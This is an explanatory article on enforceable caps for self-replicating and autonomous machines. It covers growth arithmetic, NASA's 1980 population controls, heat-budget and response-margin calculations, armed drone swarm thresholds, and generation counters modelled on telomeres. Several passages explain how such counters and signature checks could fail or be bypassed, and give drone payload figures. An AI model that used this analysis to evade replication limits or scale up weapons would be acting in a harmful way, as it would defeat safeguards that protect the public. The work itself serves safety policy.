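# Enforceable caps on the number of self-replicating and autonomous machines

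## Replicating machines, autonomous machines and what a cap would count

A cap on machine numbers limits how many machines of a given kind may operate at one time. If a city allows 500 rental scooters, for example, an inspector can check the cap by counting them. Self-replication and autonomy make a cap harder to keep. Machines that copy themselves can exceed the limit without any action by their owner. Autonomous machines do not need trained operators, so a shortage of operators no longer limits their number.

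A replicator is a machine that can build a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to organise one in the late 1940s, and the history *From Idea to Reality* describes his design. A building unit reads an instruction tape and constructs whatever machine the tape describes. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit runs the other two in order. If the tape describes these three units, they produce a second set with its own tape. Because the machine uses the tape both as instructions and as something to copy, the tape does not need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on without end.

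Replicators differ widely in how much their surroundings must supply ready-made. In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose built wooden blocks of two shapes that slid along a narrow channel. Loose blocks never linked up, however hard he shook the channel. Once he put in a single linked pair, the blocks that knocked against it tipped into position and formed more pairs of the same kind. Penrose called a structure self-reproducing if it did this "after having been placed in a suitable environment". For his blocks, that environment had to include a supply of finished parts and a hand to shake them. The replicators that worry people are free-living ones, which would collect their own energy and raw materials outdoors.

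An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs that work through tasks with many steps without asking for instructions at each step. A machine can be autonomous without being a replicator, or a replicator without being autonomous, such as a factory that could copy itself under remote control. A computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next, is both.

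A nanobot is a hypothetical robot about a micrometre across or smaller, built with parts placed molecule by molecule. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, came to believe that large-scale molecular manufacture does not need self-replicating machines, a position he argued in a paper reported in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Popular accounts tend to assume that nanobots would replicate, since any useful job would take vast numbers of them. The usual alternative to self-replication is a nanofactory, a proposed desktop-sized machine that makes products from molecules and whose working parts cannot run outside it. Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a device for use in the human body should be made in a controlled factory and be unable to copy itself, which would also make it smaller and simpler.

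### Growth by copying and growth by output

If every machine in a population copies itself, and the copies do too, the population doubles over and over at a fixed interval, the doubling time. Starting from N0 machines, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/doubling time)

A factory with a fixed output adds the same number of machines each week, so the total rises in a straight line. Suppose ten replicators double in number every week, while a factory starts with ten ordinary machines in the field and makes 100 more each week.

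| Week | Replicators | Factory-made machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 320 | 510 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 1,010 |
| 15 | 327,680 | 1,510 |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 2,010 |

For the first few weeks, the factory's machines outnumber the replicators. With a cap of 10,000, the replicators reach the limit just before the end of week ten and the factory's machines reach it around week 100. Raising the cap to 100,000 delays this by another 900 weeks, or about 17 years, for the factory's machines and by a little over three weeks for the replicators. Replicators at half their cap are one doubling time away from reaching it, however high it is.

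The formula describes unhindered growth. In practice, machines break down, so the doubling time must account for these losses, and growth stops when parts, energy or room run out. There is no reason to expect growth to stop below the cap.

### Caps, production limits and bans

People use "limit" for rules that work differently. A cap restricts how many machines may operate at once, while a production limit restricts how many may be added in a given period without directly restricting the total. If manufacturers build all 1,000 drones they are allowed each month and each drone lasts five years, the fleet grows to 60,000 and levels off there, because retirements then match production.

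The effect of a production limit on replicators depends on whether it applies to each machine or to the whole population. If each machine may make at most one copy a month, the population can still double every month, and a single machine can have more than a million descendants after twenty months. If the whole population may add at most 1,000 machines a month, growth is linear, like the factory's, but each machine needs a way to check whether the month's quota has been used up.

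A ban is a cap of zero. An inspector enforcing a ban does not need to count machines, because finding one is enough to show a breach. Under a cap of 10,000, an inspector who finds one machine must also know how many others there are. The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for molecular nanotechnology that took its final form in 1999 and 2000, contain a ban. According to Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to draft the code, it requires that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". This rule bans all free-living replicators but does not limit the number that can work only inside a factory.

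### From Moore to Drexler

People have wanted to limit replicators since the first proposal to make money from them. In that proposal, *Artificial Living Plants*, Edward Moore (1956) asked readers of *Scientific American* to imagine a machine on the seashore that would run on sunlight and draw its materials from air, sea water and sand. It would refine these into wires, gears and tanks and assemble them into a copy of itself. Owners would then harvest the machines for materials such as magnesium, much as farmers harvest cotton. Moore admitted that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler to design, but he argued for the "plant" because its numbers would grow exponentially. With a net reproduction time of one year, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 years.

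He wrote that the machines "could not be allowed to reproduce indefinitely" because they would soon fill the oceans and the continents. He called for international controls and for the allocation of areas for production and harvesting, and he expected ecologists to object that the machines would compete with real plants for sunlight. He also thought it safer to have the machines copy themselves exactly than to let them mutate. Later writers often describe his machines as self-reproducing barges. His article does not use the word "barge", though Freitas and Merkle point to factory barges in a 1962 Poul Anderson story that drew on it.

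In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, a lecture given at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose progeny would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens (Dyson, 1972). He warned that the technology, if used unwisely, was "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He thought that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth, for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and leave the mining of the oceans to corals and oysters. He thought the proper place for the machines was the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they could multiply without risk to the Earth's ecology. Dyson gave no figure for the limit and no means of enforcing it, and he assumed that the machines' programs would always remain under human control.

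NASA, the American space agency, became interested in self-replicating machines because of cost. At a workshop in Woods Hole in June 1979, a working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of delivered machinery. Freitas and Merkle report that the group estimated this would take 6,000 years with machinery that only made solar cells, and less than 20 years with machinery that also copied itself. NASA then paid for a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara, which opened on 23 June 1980. Its leaders had informally agreed to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, came in the third week and insisted that the study include it, and four participants split off to form their own team.

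*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) proposed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use lunar soil and sunlight to produce goods and build further factories, under remote control from Earth. Much of the study concerned closure, which is whether such a system can make every material and part it needs and carry out every assembly step. Without closure, replication stops at the first missing component. The NASA leadership that took over in 1981 under a new administration did not fund a continuation.

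One short passage of the study, headed "SRS population control" (SRS stood for self-replicating systems), is an early list of ways to hold a machine population to a chosen number. The number itself came from demand. Planners would work out how much product they wanted and by when, and derive from that how many factories to allow and over how many generations. The team then listed these controls:

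- a cutoff command in the machine's "genetic" instructions, which marks off one generation at each copying and ends replication at the last;
- a remote signal from Earth that cuts the main power of one factory, a group of factories or all of them;
- sensitivity to crowding, so that machines in a dense population become infertile, shut down, report to a central plant for disassembly, or even fight and cannibalise one another;
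- predator machines, which take other machines apart, either a single type or any foreign machine they meet.

The team intended the cutoff command and the power cut for whole factories. It was less sure about machines between about 100 kilograms and ten tonnes, which might be hard to stop once they began multiplying. It discussed crowding responses and predators mainly for these smaller machines.

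Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) shifted the discussion from replicators weighing tonnes to replicators measured in atoms. Freitas and Merkle reproduce his central calculation. A replicator of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also replicated, the population would double 36 times in that period, to almost 69 billion. Drexler also warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This is popularly called "grey goo". Freitas later called it ecophagy, the consumption of living matter by replicators copying themselves.

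### What exists now

Nobody has built a free-living nanobot replicator, a nanoscale machine that can gather its own materials outdoors and make another like itself. Existing systems each have some of the required abilities.

The smallest programmable robots are autonomous but cannot copy themselves. In December 2025 Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) announced swimming robots of about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, each with a computer, temperature sensors and solar cells. ("Smallest" is the universities' own claim.) Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute*, explain that roboticists had struggled to fit any onboard information processing into robots smaller than a millimetre. The new robots run on 75 nanowatts, can swim for months under an LED and cost about a penny each.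 They are still far larger than a nanobot, with some three million times the volume of a cube one micrometre on a side. The researchers make them by the hundred on wafers, as chipmakers make chips, so their number grows linearly with factory production.

Some DNA structures made in laboratories can copy themselves but do little else. Chemists at New York University have made small rafts of folded DNA that act as templates. Matching pieces settle onto a raft from the surrounding solution, ultraviolet light bonds them together, and heat releases the new raft. The population can grow exponentially, but only while the chemists supply finished pieces and run the cycle of light and heat. Penrose's blocks similarly depended on him.

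In 2021, biologists and computer scientists in Vermont and Massachusetts reported a different kind of replication in xenobots, which are clusters of living frog cells less than a millimetre across. Xenobots swimming in a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into heaps, and a large enough heap developed into a new swimming cluster. The lineages died out after a few rounds, and the xenobots could not replicate without loose cells in the dish.

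Larger machines have not got much further. *More Recent Developments*, a survey that draws on reviews of work up to 2019, describes robots that assemble copies of themselves from prepared modules in specialised surroundings, and 3D printers that still could not produce a complete robot unaided. The replicators people live with are organisms. Freitas and Merkle argue that people have managed these, from horses down to bacteria, for thousands of years and have mostly done it well. The comparison is partly fair, but few people would cite the control of bacteria or insects as a model for keeping a population to a stated number.

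### What counts as one machine

A cap needs a unit to count, and the older proposals show how hard that unit can be to define. Dyson's egg machine starts as one object and ends as an industrial complex. The NASA team did not require each new factory to be an exact copy of the last, and expected operators on Earth to improve, reorganise or enlarge later ones. A cap on the number of factories would then allow one factory to grow a hundredfold, and a cap on factories of a named design would stop applying once the design changed.

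Machines that could replicate but don't are also hard to count. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss selling factories that lack one vital piece of software or one process, so that they make goods but no more factories. They foresee a black market in "bootstrap kits" to restore the missing ability. A cap that counts only working replicators would miss these factories until someone installed a kit. The phrase "in operation" raises a similar problem because it leaves out machines in storage. Stored drones can't increase in number, but a single dormant replicator could start copying itself if it got out.

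Serial numbers can help inspectors count some machines. Each of the Pennsylvania and Michigan robots has a unique address, which lets the researchers load a different program into each one, and a manufacturer could keep a register of such addresses. But a replicator that copies itself exactly, as Moore advised, would also copy its serial number, so an inspector who found the same number twice could not tell whether she had seen one machine or two.

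## How a safe number could be calculated

The NASA team of 1980 based its number of machines on demand, which doesn't show how many would be safe. A calculation of a safe number has to start from some harm and work backwards. One such calculation starts from the heat that machines give off in normal operation. Another starts from a failure in which every permitted machine begins to copy itself, and finds the largest number of machines that people could still stop in time.

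### A heat budget

Every working machine gives off heat, and enough waste heat would change the climate. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, used this to calculate the maximum mass of nanorobots that could run at once. The "hypsithermal limit", a term he credits to climatologists, is the rate at which people could release heat before seriously disturbing the planet's energy balance.

Freitas put the limit at about 10^15 watts. For comparison, the Earth receives about 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and human technology gave off about 1.2 × 10^13 watts in 1998. Climatologists had speculated that an extra 2 × 10^15 watts might melt the polar ice caps. His figure is half that, and he called it "fairly liberal".

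He then assumed that nanorobots give off 10^7 watts per cubic metre of machinery while they work, and that the world's population settles near 10 billion. The rest is division:

- 10^15 watts ÷ 10^7 watts per cubic metre = 10^8 cubic metres of working nanorobots;
- at the density of water, that volume weighs 10^11 kilograms;
- shared among 10^10 people, it comes to 10 kilograms each.

If each nanorobot has a volume of one cubic micrometre and gives off ten picowatts (ten trillionths of a watt), ten kilograms of them would contain 10^16 machines. Together they would give off 100 kilowatts, about fifty times the average person's share of the world's energy use in 1998. The allowance covers only machines at work, so people could keep any number in storage.

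The result depends on the choice of 10^15 watts as the limit. Freitas thought that the heat people already released might be within a factor of ten of an important threshold, and that the public might insist on a limit of 10^13 watts. That would cut the allowance to 100 grams per person. It would also leave nothing for nanorobots unless they replaced other machinery, because people had passed 10^13 watts by 1998. The allowance could be larger for machines that run on sunlight the ground would have absorbed anyway, because they add much less new heat than the method assumes.

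Freitas doubted that engineering could get around the limit. Giant sunshades in orbit, for example, would devastate photosynthesis. He calculated that even an Earth with no atmosphere could shed only about 2 × 10^16 extra watts without warming, so he expected further growth to happen in space.

The same method works for a single living cell. Freitas judged that a cell can tolerate about 10^6 watts of heat per cubic metre. A cell 20 micrometres across could therefore tolerate 8,000 picowatts, the heat from 800 nanorobots at ten picowatts each. Those 800 would fill a tenth of the cell, so crowding might set a lower limit than heat.

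A heat budget protects only against overheating. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that it would take 5 trillion hostile nanorobots, weighing about 40 grams in total, to kill a person in one second by drilling through their tissue. A ten-kilogram allowance is more than 200 times that mass.

### A response margin

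For replicators, a cap also has to allow for growth. Suppose that all the permitted machines start copying themselves at the same moment, through a fault or on their owners' orders. People need a time T to notice this and stop it. If the population is to stay below some dangerous number until then, the starting stock can be no larger than

cap = dangerous number × 2^(−T/doubling time)

The safe number is the dangerous number divided by the growth possible in time T. If the dangerous number is 10^15, T is ten days and the machines double every day, their number can grow 1,024-fold in that time. The cap for the whole world is therefore about 10^12 machines, compared with the 10^26 that the heat budget would have allowed. On Freitas's figure for a replicator about a micrometre in size, 10^15 machines would weigh around three kilograms and 10^12 would weigh about three grams.

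If the machines double in number every hour, they double 240 times in ten days and the formula gives 6 × 10^−58 of a machine, so no cap above zero is safe. A single machine and its copies would pass the dangerous number in about 50 hours, almost eight days before anyone could stop them.

| Doubling time | Cap when T is ten days | Longest T that permits even one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.7 × 10^14 | 349 days |
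| 1 day | 9.8 × 10^11 | 50 days |
| 12 hours | 9.5 × 10^8 | 25 days |
| 6 hours | 909 | 12 days |
| 1 hour | none | 50 hours |
| 1,000 seconds | none | 14 hours |
| 100 seconds | none | 83 minutes |

The cutoff is a doubling time of about 4.8 hours. Freitas uses far shorter estimates for nanoscale replicators. He takes 1,000 seconds for a general-purpose manufacturing system from Drexler's calculation, and gives 100 seconds as a minimum for a simplified machine that makes only itself.

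Misjudging the doubling time throws the cap off far more than misjudging the dangerous number. If the true dangerous number is a tenth of what planners believe, their cap is ten times too high. But if the machines double every 12 hours instead of every day, the 10^12 permitted machines become about 10^18 in ten days, a thousand times the dangerous number.

The doubling time also depends on where the machines are. Freitas found that early diamond-like designs could replicate up to 41 times more slowly while waiting for sulphur, which is scarce relative to what they would need. At the slowest rate, a machine that otherwise copies itself in 1,000 seconds would take over 11 hours, and the formula would permit about 450 million of them. Someone could redesign the machine to use less sulphur, so a cautious planner would use the shortest doubling time it could reach anywhere.

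The dangerous number of replicators could be calculated from the strength of the defence. Freitas points out that defensive machines which do not replicate can keep the number of replicators steady if they destroy them as fast as new ones appear. If a defender takes 100 seconds to find and destroy a replicator of its own size, and the replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one defender can keep ten replicators from increasing. With 10^14 defenders ready, the number of replicators would start to grow once it passed 10^15.

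T is harder to determine because it must be measured from the first act of copying, not from the alarm. In Freitas's "gray dust" scenario, airborne replicators run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from gases in the air. Starting from one machine, the dust would take 1.85 days to reach 1% of full opacity, roughly the point at which instruments could detect the dimming, and 2.0 days to reach 100%. That leaves about three and a half hours to respond. A lower starting number would delay the alarm without lengthening that interval. A lower cap therefore helps only if someone monitors the permitted machines and can tell when they start to copy.

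The formula assumes unhindered growth, but crowding can slow replication. Freitas and Merkle give the example of six-sided machines packed together on a flat surface, which run out of free sides after five generations. After that, only the machines at the edge can copy themselves, and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. But three kilograms of microscopic machines would have plenty of room. Freitas and Merkle also note that starting from many well-separated places postpones the slowdown, and machines in everyday use would already be spread among many owners.

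### Why machines that cannot replicate escape the result

A machine that cannot copy itself has no doubling time, so while people are responding the stock grows only by what factories add. The formula becomes

cap = dangerous number − (daily factory output × T in days)

If factories make 10^12 machines a day, ten days of delay add 10^13, and the cap is 9.9 × 10^14. A delay of 100 days would lower it to 9 × 10^14. For replicators that double every day, the same delay would lower the cap to less than one machine. The factory calculation fails if the factories can build more factories, because their output would then double as well.

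Freitas's recommendations fit this result. He called for an immediate international moratorium (a cap of zero) on free-living replicators built as hardware. For defence, he preferred machines that cannot replicate, which governments could make in advance and store in very large numbers.

### Units, mass or power

Freitas converted the heat budget, which is a limit on power, into a number of machines by assuming that each gives off ten picowatts. He warns in a footnote that if each gave off 1,000 picowatts, the limit would be about 100 times lower. If regulators capped nanorobots at 10^26 on the ten-picowatt assumption, owners could switch to 1,000-picowatt machines, stay within the cap and release 10^17 watts, more than half as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun.

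Counting mass does not solve this. To clear gray dust from the air, Freitas proposed a fleet of 4.4 × 10^22 nanorobots towing a fine net. The fleet would weigh 8.8 × 10^7 kilograms, less than a thousandth of the mass that his heat budget allows. But each machine would need about 6,600 picowatts to pull its piece of net through the air, so together they would use nearly a third of the power allowance. (They would run on sunlight, so not all of that would be extra heat.)

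Power is therefore the right thing to count if the worry is heat, but it is a poor measure of other dangers. A dormant replicator uses no power, and a drone's power use is little guide to how many people it could kill. Caps on weapons could instead be based on the number of units, the payload or some measure of capability.

### Thresholds for armed swarms

The case for limiting the number of autonomous weapons rests on how few people it takes to use them. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) observed that a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to carry them, while a million autonomous weapons need only a few people to buy and program them. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a possible weapon: a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish,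 carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. In what he calls a speculative scenario, a shipping container could hold a million of them. The World Economic Forum (2022) used the same image when it urged states to stop non-state groups from building very large numbers of weapons out of civilian products.

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued that armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves are weapons of mass destruction. He defines a swarm as drones that share information and adjust to one another to pursue a common goal. He argued that current technology could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that an attacker can add drones until the swarm passes any casualty threshold. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021),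 he added that larger swarms also make accidents worse, because even a very small error rate produces many errors among 10,000 drones, and one drone could pass its mistake on to all the rest.

The issue has since become less hypothetical. In May 2021, Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*. Choussat (2026) argues that drones could threaten large numbers of civilians well before they can pick out hardened targets on a battlefield.

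Calling these swarms weapons of mass destruction would not in itself cap their number. Kallenborn expects the label to bring them under the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which would ban states from placing them on the sea floor or in space but would not limit them anywhere else. The label also doesn't depend on how many drones a swarm contains. Kallenborn grants that a swarm with one lightly armed drone could not cause mass casualties, but replies that almost all traditional weapons of mass destruction also come in trivial sizes.

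He did suggest a rough threshold, in the Forbes article behind AviationPros' *U.S. Army's New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction*. A swarm with munitions equivalent to a thousand M67 hand grenades would probably count as a weapon of mass destruction. An M67 holds roughly 180 grams of explosive, so if "equivalent" refers to weight of explosive, the threshold is about 180 kilograms. About 130 Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which carry three pounds each, would reach it, as would 60,000 of Russell's quadcopters, which carry three grams each. A swarm of 50,000 of those quadcopters would fall below the threshold, although each could kill someone.

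Russell writes that an attack can grow smoothly from ten casualties to a hundred thousand without crossing any identifiable threshold. Kallenborn took a similar view in a Modern War Institute article on when a swarm attack should justify military intervention. He contrasted a 10,000-drone attack on civilians with a two-drone attack on a military base, and thought an exact threshold between them "likely to be impossible". The harm from a given number of drones also depends on the defences, since a city protected by nets would suffer less. One objection to singling out swarms at all, published in War on the Rocks, is that cheap ways to cause widespread destruction have existed since the early industrial age.

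A cap can work even if there is no natural place to set it. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and they work because the police can measure speed. Swarm size is much harder to measure. Under Kallenborn's definition, drones miles apart belong to one swarm if they share information and a goal. Two separate fleets of 6,000 drones would become a swarm of 12,000 as soon as someone linked their software, and an inspector would see no difference. A limit on how many drones each owner may have would be easier to check than a limit on swarm size.

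A cap on drones would need a rule about which drones count. Kallenborn describes mixed swarms in which some drones carry weapons, while others scout, relay messages or act as decoys. If only armed drones count, an owner can make them deadlier by adding scouts. If all drones count, an unarmed decoy uses up as much of the cap as an armed drone. Arms-control treaties settle such questions with agreed counting rules.

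### What a cap on units rewards

If a rule limits the number of machines, owners who want more from their fleets will replace small drones with larger ones, and simple drones with ones that fly further or aim better. If the rule limits total payload instead, owners can do best by splitting it among as many small machines as possible. The table uses the payloads Russell gives for two existing weapons and for his imagined quadcopter.

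| Weapon | Explosive in each | Total explosive under a cap of 1,000 units | Units under a cap of one tonne of explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's quadcopter | 3 grams | 3 kilograms | 333,000 |
| Kargu-2 | 1.4 kilograms | 1.4 tonnes | 735 |
| Harpy 2 | 23 kilograms | 23 tonnes | 43 |

Either cap alone would barely restrict the machines at one end of the table. Applying both would limit a fleet of quadcopters to 1,000 and a fleet of Harpies to 43. Neither cap would limit improvements in software, which could make the same 1,000 drones much more dangerous without adding weight.

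Another approach is to ban autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would limit their numbers indirectly. Russell reports that some participants considered this at a meeting of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons in late 2019. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. If every weapon had to weigh at least a kilogram, a million of them would weigh at least 1,000 tonnes and would no longer fit in one container. Russell thinks a minimum size would be better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to push constantly for smaller weapons and a black market to appear.

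With replicators, a cap on units rewards faster copying. An owner allowed 10^12 machines on the assumption that they double once a day gains a great deal by upgrading to machines that double twice a day. One remedy, based on the response-margin formula, is to count each machine as the number it could become within the response time, T. If T is ten days, a machine that doubles daily would count as 1,024, one that doubles every 12 hours as about a million, and one that cannot replicate as one. The owner's total would have to stay below the dangerous number. After an upgrade from daily to 12-hour doubling, each machine would use about a thousand times as much of the allowance, provided that the inspectors knew the true doubling time.

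## Counters that stop replication after a set number of generations

If a machine can copy itself only a fixed number of times, the population stops growing even when nobody notices a problem. The 1980 NASA team listed a built-in generation cutoff among its controls. Alex Ellery, an engineer who wants to use self-replicating machines to industrialise the Moon, has since worked out how to build one. His design, in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), is based on telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. Most human cells lose 50 to 200 bases of telomere each time they divide, and they stop dividing when the telomeres get too short, after about 50 divisions (the Hayflick limit).

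### A tail of blank memory cells

Ellery's machine stores its blueprint in magnetic core memory, a grid of small magnetic rings threaded with wires, where each ring holds one bit. He chose it because it tolerates radiation and the machines could make it from materials on the Moon. Blank memory cells precede the blueprint, one for each generation still allowed.

The tail has to be separate from the blueprint. In von Neumann's scheme, a replicator duplicates its instruction tape without interpreting it, so if the tape contained the number 13, every copy would contain 13 too. Ellery's machine therefore shortens the tail before it copies anything:

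1. The parent removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter controls how many offspring the parent builds in this generation, nominally two.
3. The parent assembles a blank memory for an offspring, with a tail of the new, shorter length.
4. The parent copies the blueprint into the blank memory.

At the end of a generation, the parent and both offspring have tails of the same length. A dividing cell becomes its two daughters, so only the daughters need shorter telomeres. A machine still exists after copying itself, and it could keep producing offspring for as long as it lasted if its own tail did not shorten.

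Ellery has the machine physically remove the cell because he considers this more robust than lowering a stored number. A software error could change a number but could not by itself replace missing hardware. The protection is incomplete because a machine that builds tails for its offspring could also build a longer one.

### How many machines a tail allows

Ellery gives the population as

P = (1 + r)^i

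where r is the number of offspring per generation and i is the number of generations. With two offspring, the population triples each time, so a tail of 13 cells allows 3^13 machines, or 1,594,323. For exploring the Galaxy he suggests 24 generations. The formula then gives 3^24, about 282 billion, although the paper prints 424 billion. The printed figure matches the sum 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3^24, and Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, had used a sum of this kind in 2019. The sum is too high because 3^24 already includes the machines from earlier generations.

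Freitas and Merkle describe a stricter rule, under which each machine produces one brood and then permanently stops replicating. With broods of two, the total after 13 generations is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^13, which is 2^14 − 1, or 16,383. After two generations, this rule allows seven machines and Ellery's allows nine, but after 13 generations Ellery's allows 97 times as many.

Under either rule, the total depends heavily on the number of offspring. Every figure in this table assumes 13 generations.

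| Offspring per generation | Parents keep copying | Parents stop after one brood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 14 |
| 2 | 1,594,323 | 16,383 |
| 3 | 67,108,864 | 2,391,484 |
| 5 | 13,060,694,016 | 1,525,878,906 |

The tail limits the number of generations, and only the offspring counter limits the size of each generation. If the offspring counter fails to stop the parent, the parent never returns to the step that shortens its tail. Ellery identifies this as the weak point of his design. He expects the tail to be reliable when each machine builds one offspring per generation, because the machine then needs no offspring counter. Adding the counter brings a risk of uncontrolled replication, which he compares to cancer.

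Ellery accepts the risk because two offspring per generation make the population grow faster, which is true only if a parent can build both at once. If it builds them one after the other, the offspring counter adds a risk and also slows growth. The 13 generations then take 26 building periods to produce 1.59 million machines, while machines that remove a tail cell for each offspring would pass two million after 21 periods.

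With a reliable counter, people could set a safe number of first machines even if the machines double every hour. With a working 13-generation counter, each first machine can become at most 1.59 million machines, however fast it copies itself and however late people respond. If 10^15 machines would be dangerous, people could allow about 630 million first machines.

### When a counter fails

Some counter failures do little harm. A machine that misses one removal gives its descendants one extra generation. A miss at the first copying triples the final population to about 4.8 million, and a miss at the last adds six machines. If the offspring counter jams in one machine, that machine can keep building for as long as it lasts, but its offspring have working counters and their lines end on schedule. In the long run the population then grows linearly, as it would if a factory built the machines.

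Exponential growth without limit requires a failure that the offspring inherit, such as a copying error in the part of the blueprint that describes the counter. Suppose that this happens once in every million copyings. It takes 1,594,322 copyings to turn one machine into 1,594,323, so the chance of at least one runaway line is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,594,322 ≈ 80%

Reducing the chance of a runaway line to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 160 million. The one-brood rule, with its 16,382 copyings, lowers the chance to 1.6% without improving the counter. 630 million first machines would make about 10^15 copyings in total, so one failure per million copyings would produce about a billion runaway lines. Keeping the chance of even one to 1% would require a failure rate of about 10^−17.

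A runaway line can take over even if it copies itself no faster than the others, because the others stop reproducing. If one machine escapes the limit just as the other 1.59 million reach it, its descendants will equal them in number after 13 more generations. Two generations later, nine machines in ten will belong to the runaway line. If one of these loses another safeguard and copies itself faster as a result, its descendants will spread through the line by natural selection.

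Tumours get past the Hayflick limit in more than one way. Ellery reports that 85–90% of human tumours have active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres and that most healthy body cells keep switched off. Another 10–15% lengthen their telomeres by copying from one to another, and tumours can switch to this method when treatment blocks telomerase. Cells normally stop dividing while they still have some telomere left, partly because a protein called p53 responds to the shortening. Up to half of most cancers have mutations in the gene for p53. An engineer would similarly have to guard against a machine that lengthens its tail and one that fails to detect an empty tail.

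As a last layer of defence, Ellery proposes storing a computer virus in each machine, which would activate when a parent begins a third offspring in one generation. The virus would overwrite the connection weights of the neural networks that control the machine. He first considered setting every weight to zero, but metal whiskers can grow across gaps in a circuit and might restore some of the connections. He instead chose weights that make each network output its own weights, which leaves it useless for anything else. The virus would need its own way to count offspring, because it would never activate if it relied on the counter that had failed. A copying error could also damage the virus without impairing the machine's ability to replicate.

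### Error correction and encryption

Error-correcting codes can make inherited failures much rarer. One of the simplest, the Hamming (7,4) code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a particular group of data bits is odd or even. If one of the seven bits flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the machine flips it back. More elaborate codes can repair longer bursts of damage, and spacecraft often use one code inside another. Ellery and Eiben point out that the error rate falls exponentially as the resources spent on correction grow linearly.

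They write that space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits, and they consider one in 10^15 desirable for replicators. Suppose the counter's instructions take up 1,000 bits and an error in any of them disables it. Making the 1.59 million copies then involves copying about 1.59 billion of these bits. The chance of a runaway is again about 80% at one error per billion bits, but less than two in a million at one error in 10^15.

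A machine can also keep several copies of an important instruction and follow the majority. Ellery and Eiben suggest doing this for functions such as a limit on generations, with five copies, the number of computers on the Space Shuttle. Even with three copies, if each fails independently once in a million copyings, two fail together only about three times in 10^12. The chance of a runaway among 1.59 million machines then falls to about five in a million. But voting cannot correct a design fault that all the copies share, or a fault in the part that counts the votes.

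The error-correcting system can fail too. When cells lose certain DNA repair genes, they mutate a hundred to a thousand times faster, and a replicator whose error correction had failed would similarly pass on more errors to its descendants. Ellery and Eiben also acknowledge that the codes and the generation limit depend on each other. The codes keep the limit intact, but they are reliable enough only while the limit keeps the number of copies small. On one reading, their proposal would slow evolution but not stop it.

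Encryption would protect the counter by making a damaged blueprint useless. The machine would store its blueprint in encrypted form and decrypt it with a key before building a copy. With a suitable cipher, one changed bit would turn the whole blueprint into nonsense, so a mutation would stop replication instead of disabling the counter. With some other ciphers, one wrong bit in the encrypted text produces only one wrong bit in the blueprint. A designer could add a cryptographic checksum, which the machine would verify before it built anything.

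Encrypting the blueprint protects better against accidents than against deliberate tampering, because every machine needs the key to read its own blueprint and anyone who takes a machine apart can look for it. The owner could instead sign the blueprint with a secret key that never leaves the factory and give the machines only the means to check the signature. A thief could not sign an altered blueprint, but could still rebuild the machine without the part that checks signatures.

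### Daisy-chain gene drives

Biologists have tried to build a generation limit into gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a wild population by biasing inheritance. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A drive based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. This repeats in each generation, so a small release could spread to most connected populations of a species.

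In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, Noble, Min and colleagues (2019) proposed splitting a gene drive into a chain of elements. In a chain of three, C drives B, and B drives A, which carries the trait researchers want to spread. Nothing drives C, so it gradually disappears from the population. B then stops spreading and disappears, and A follows. The length of the chain limits how long the drive lasts, much as Ellery's tail limits the number of generations.

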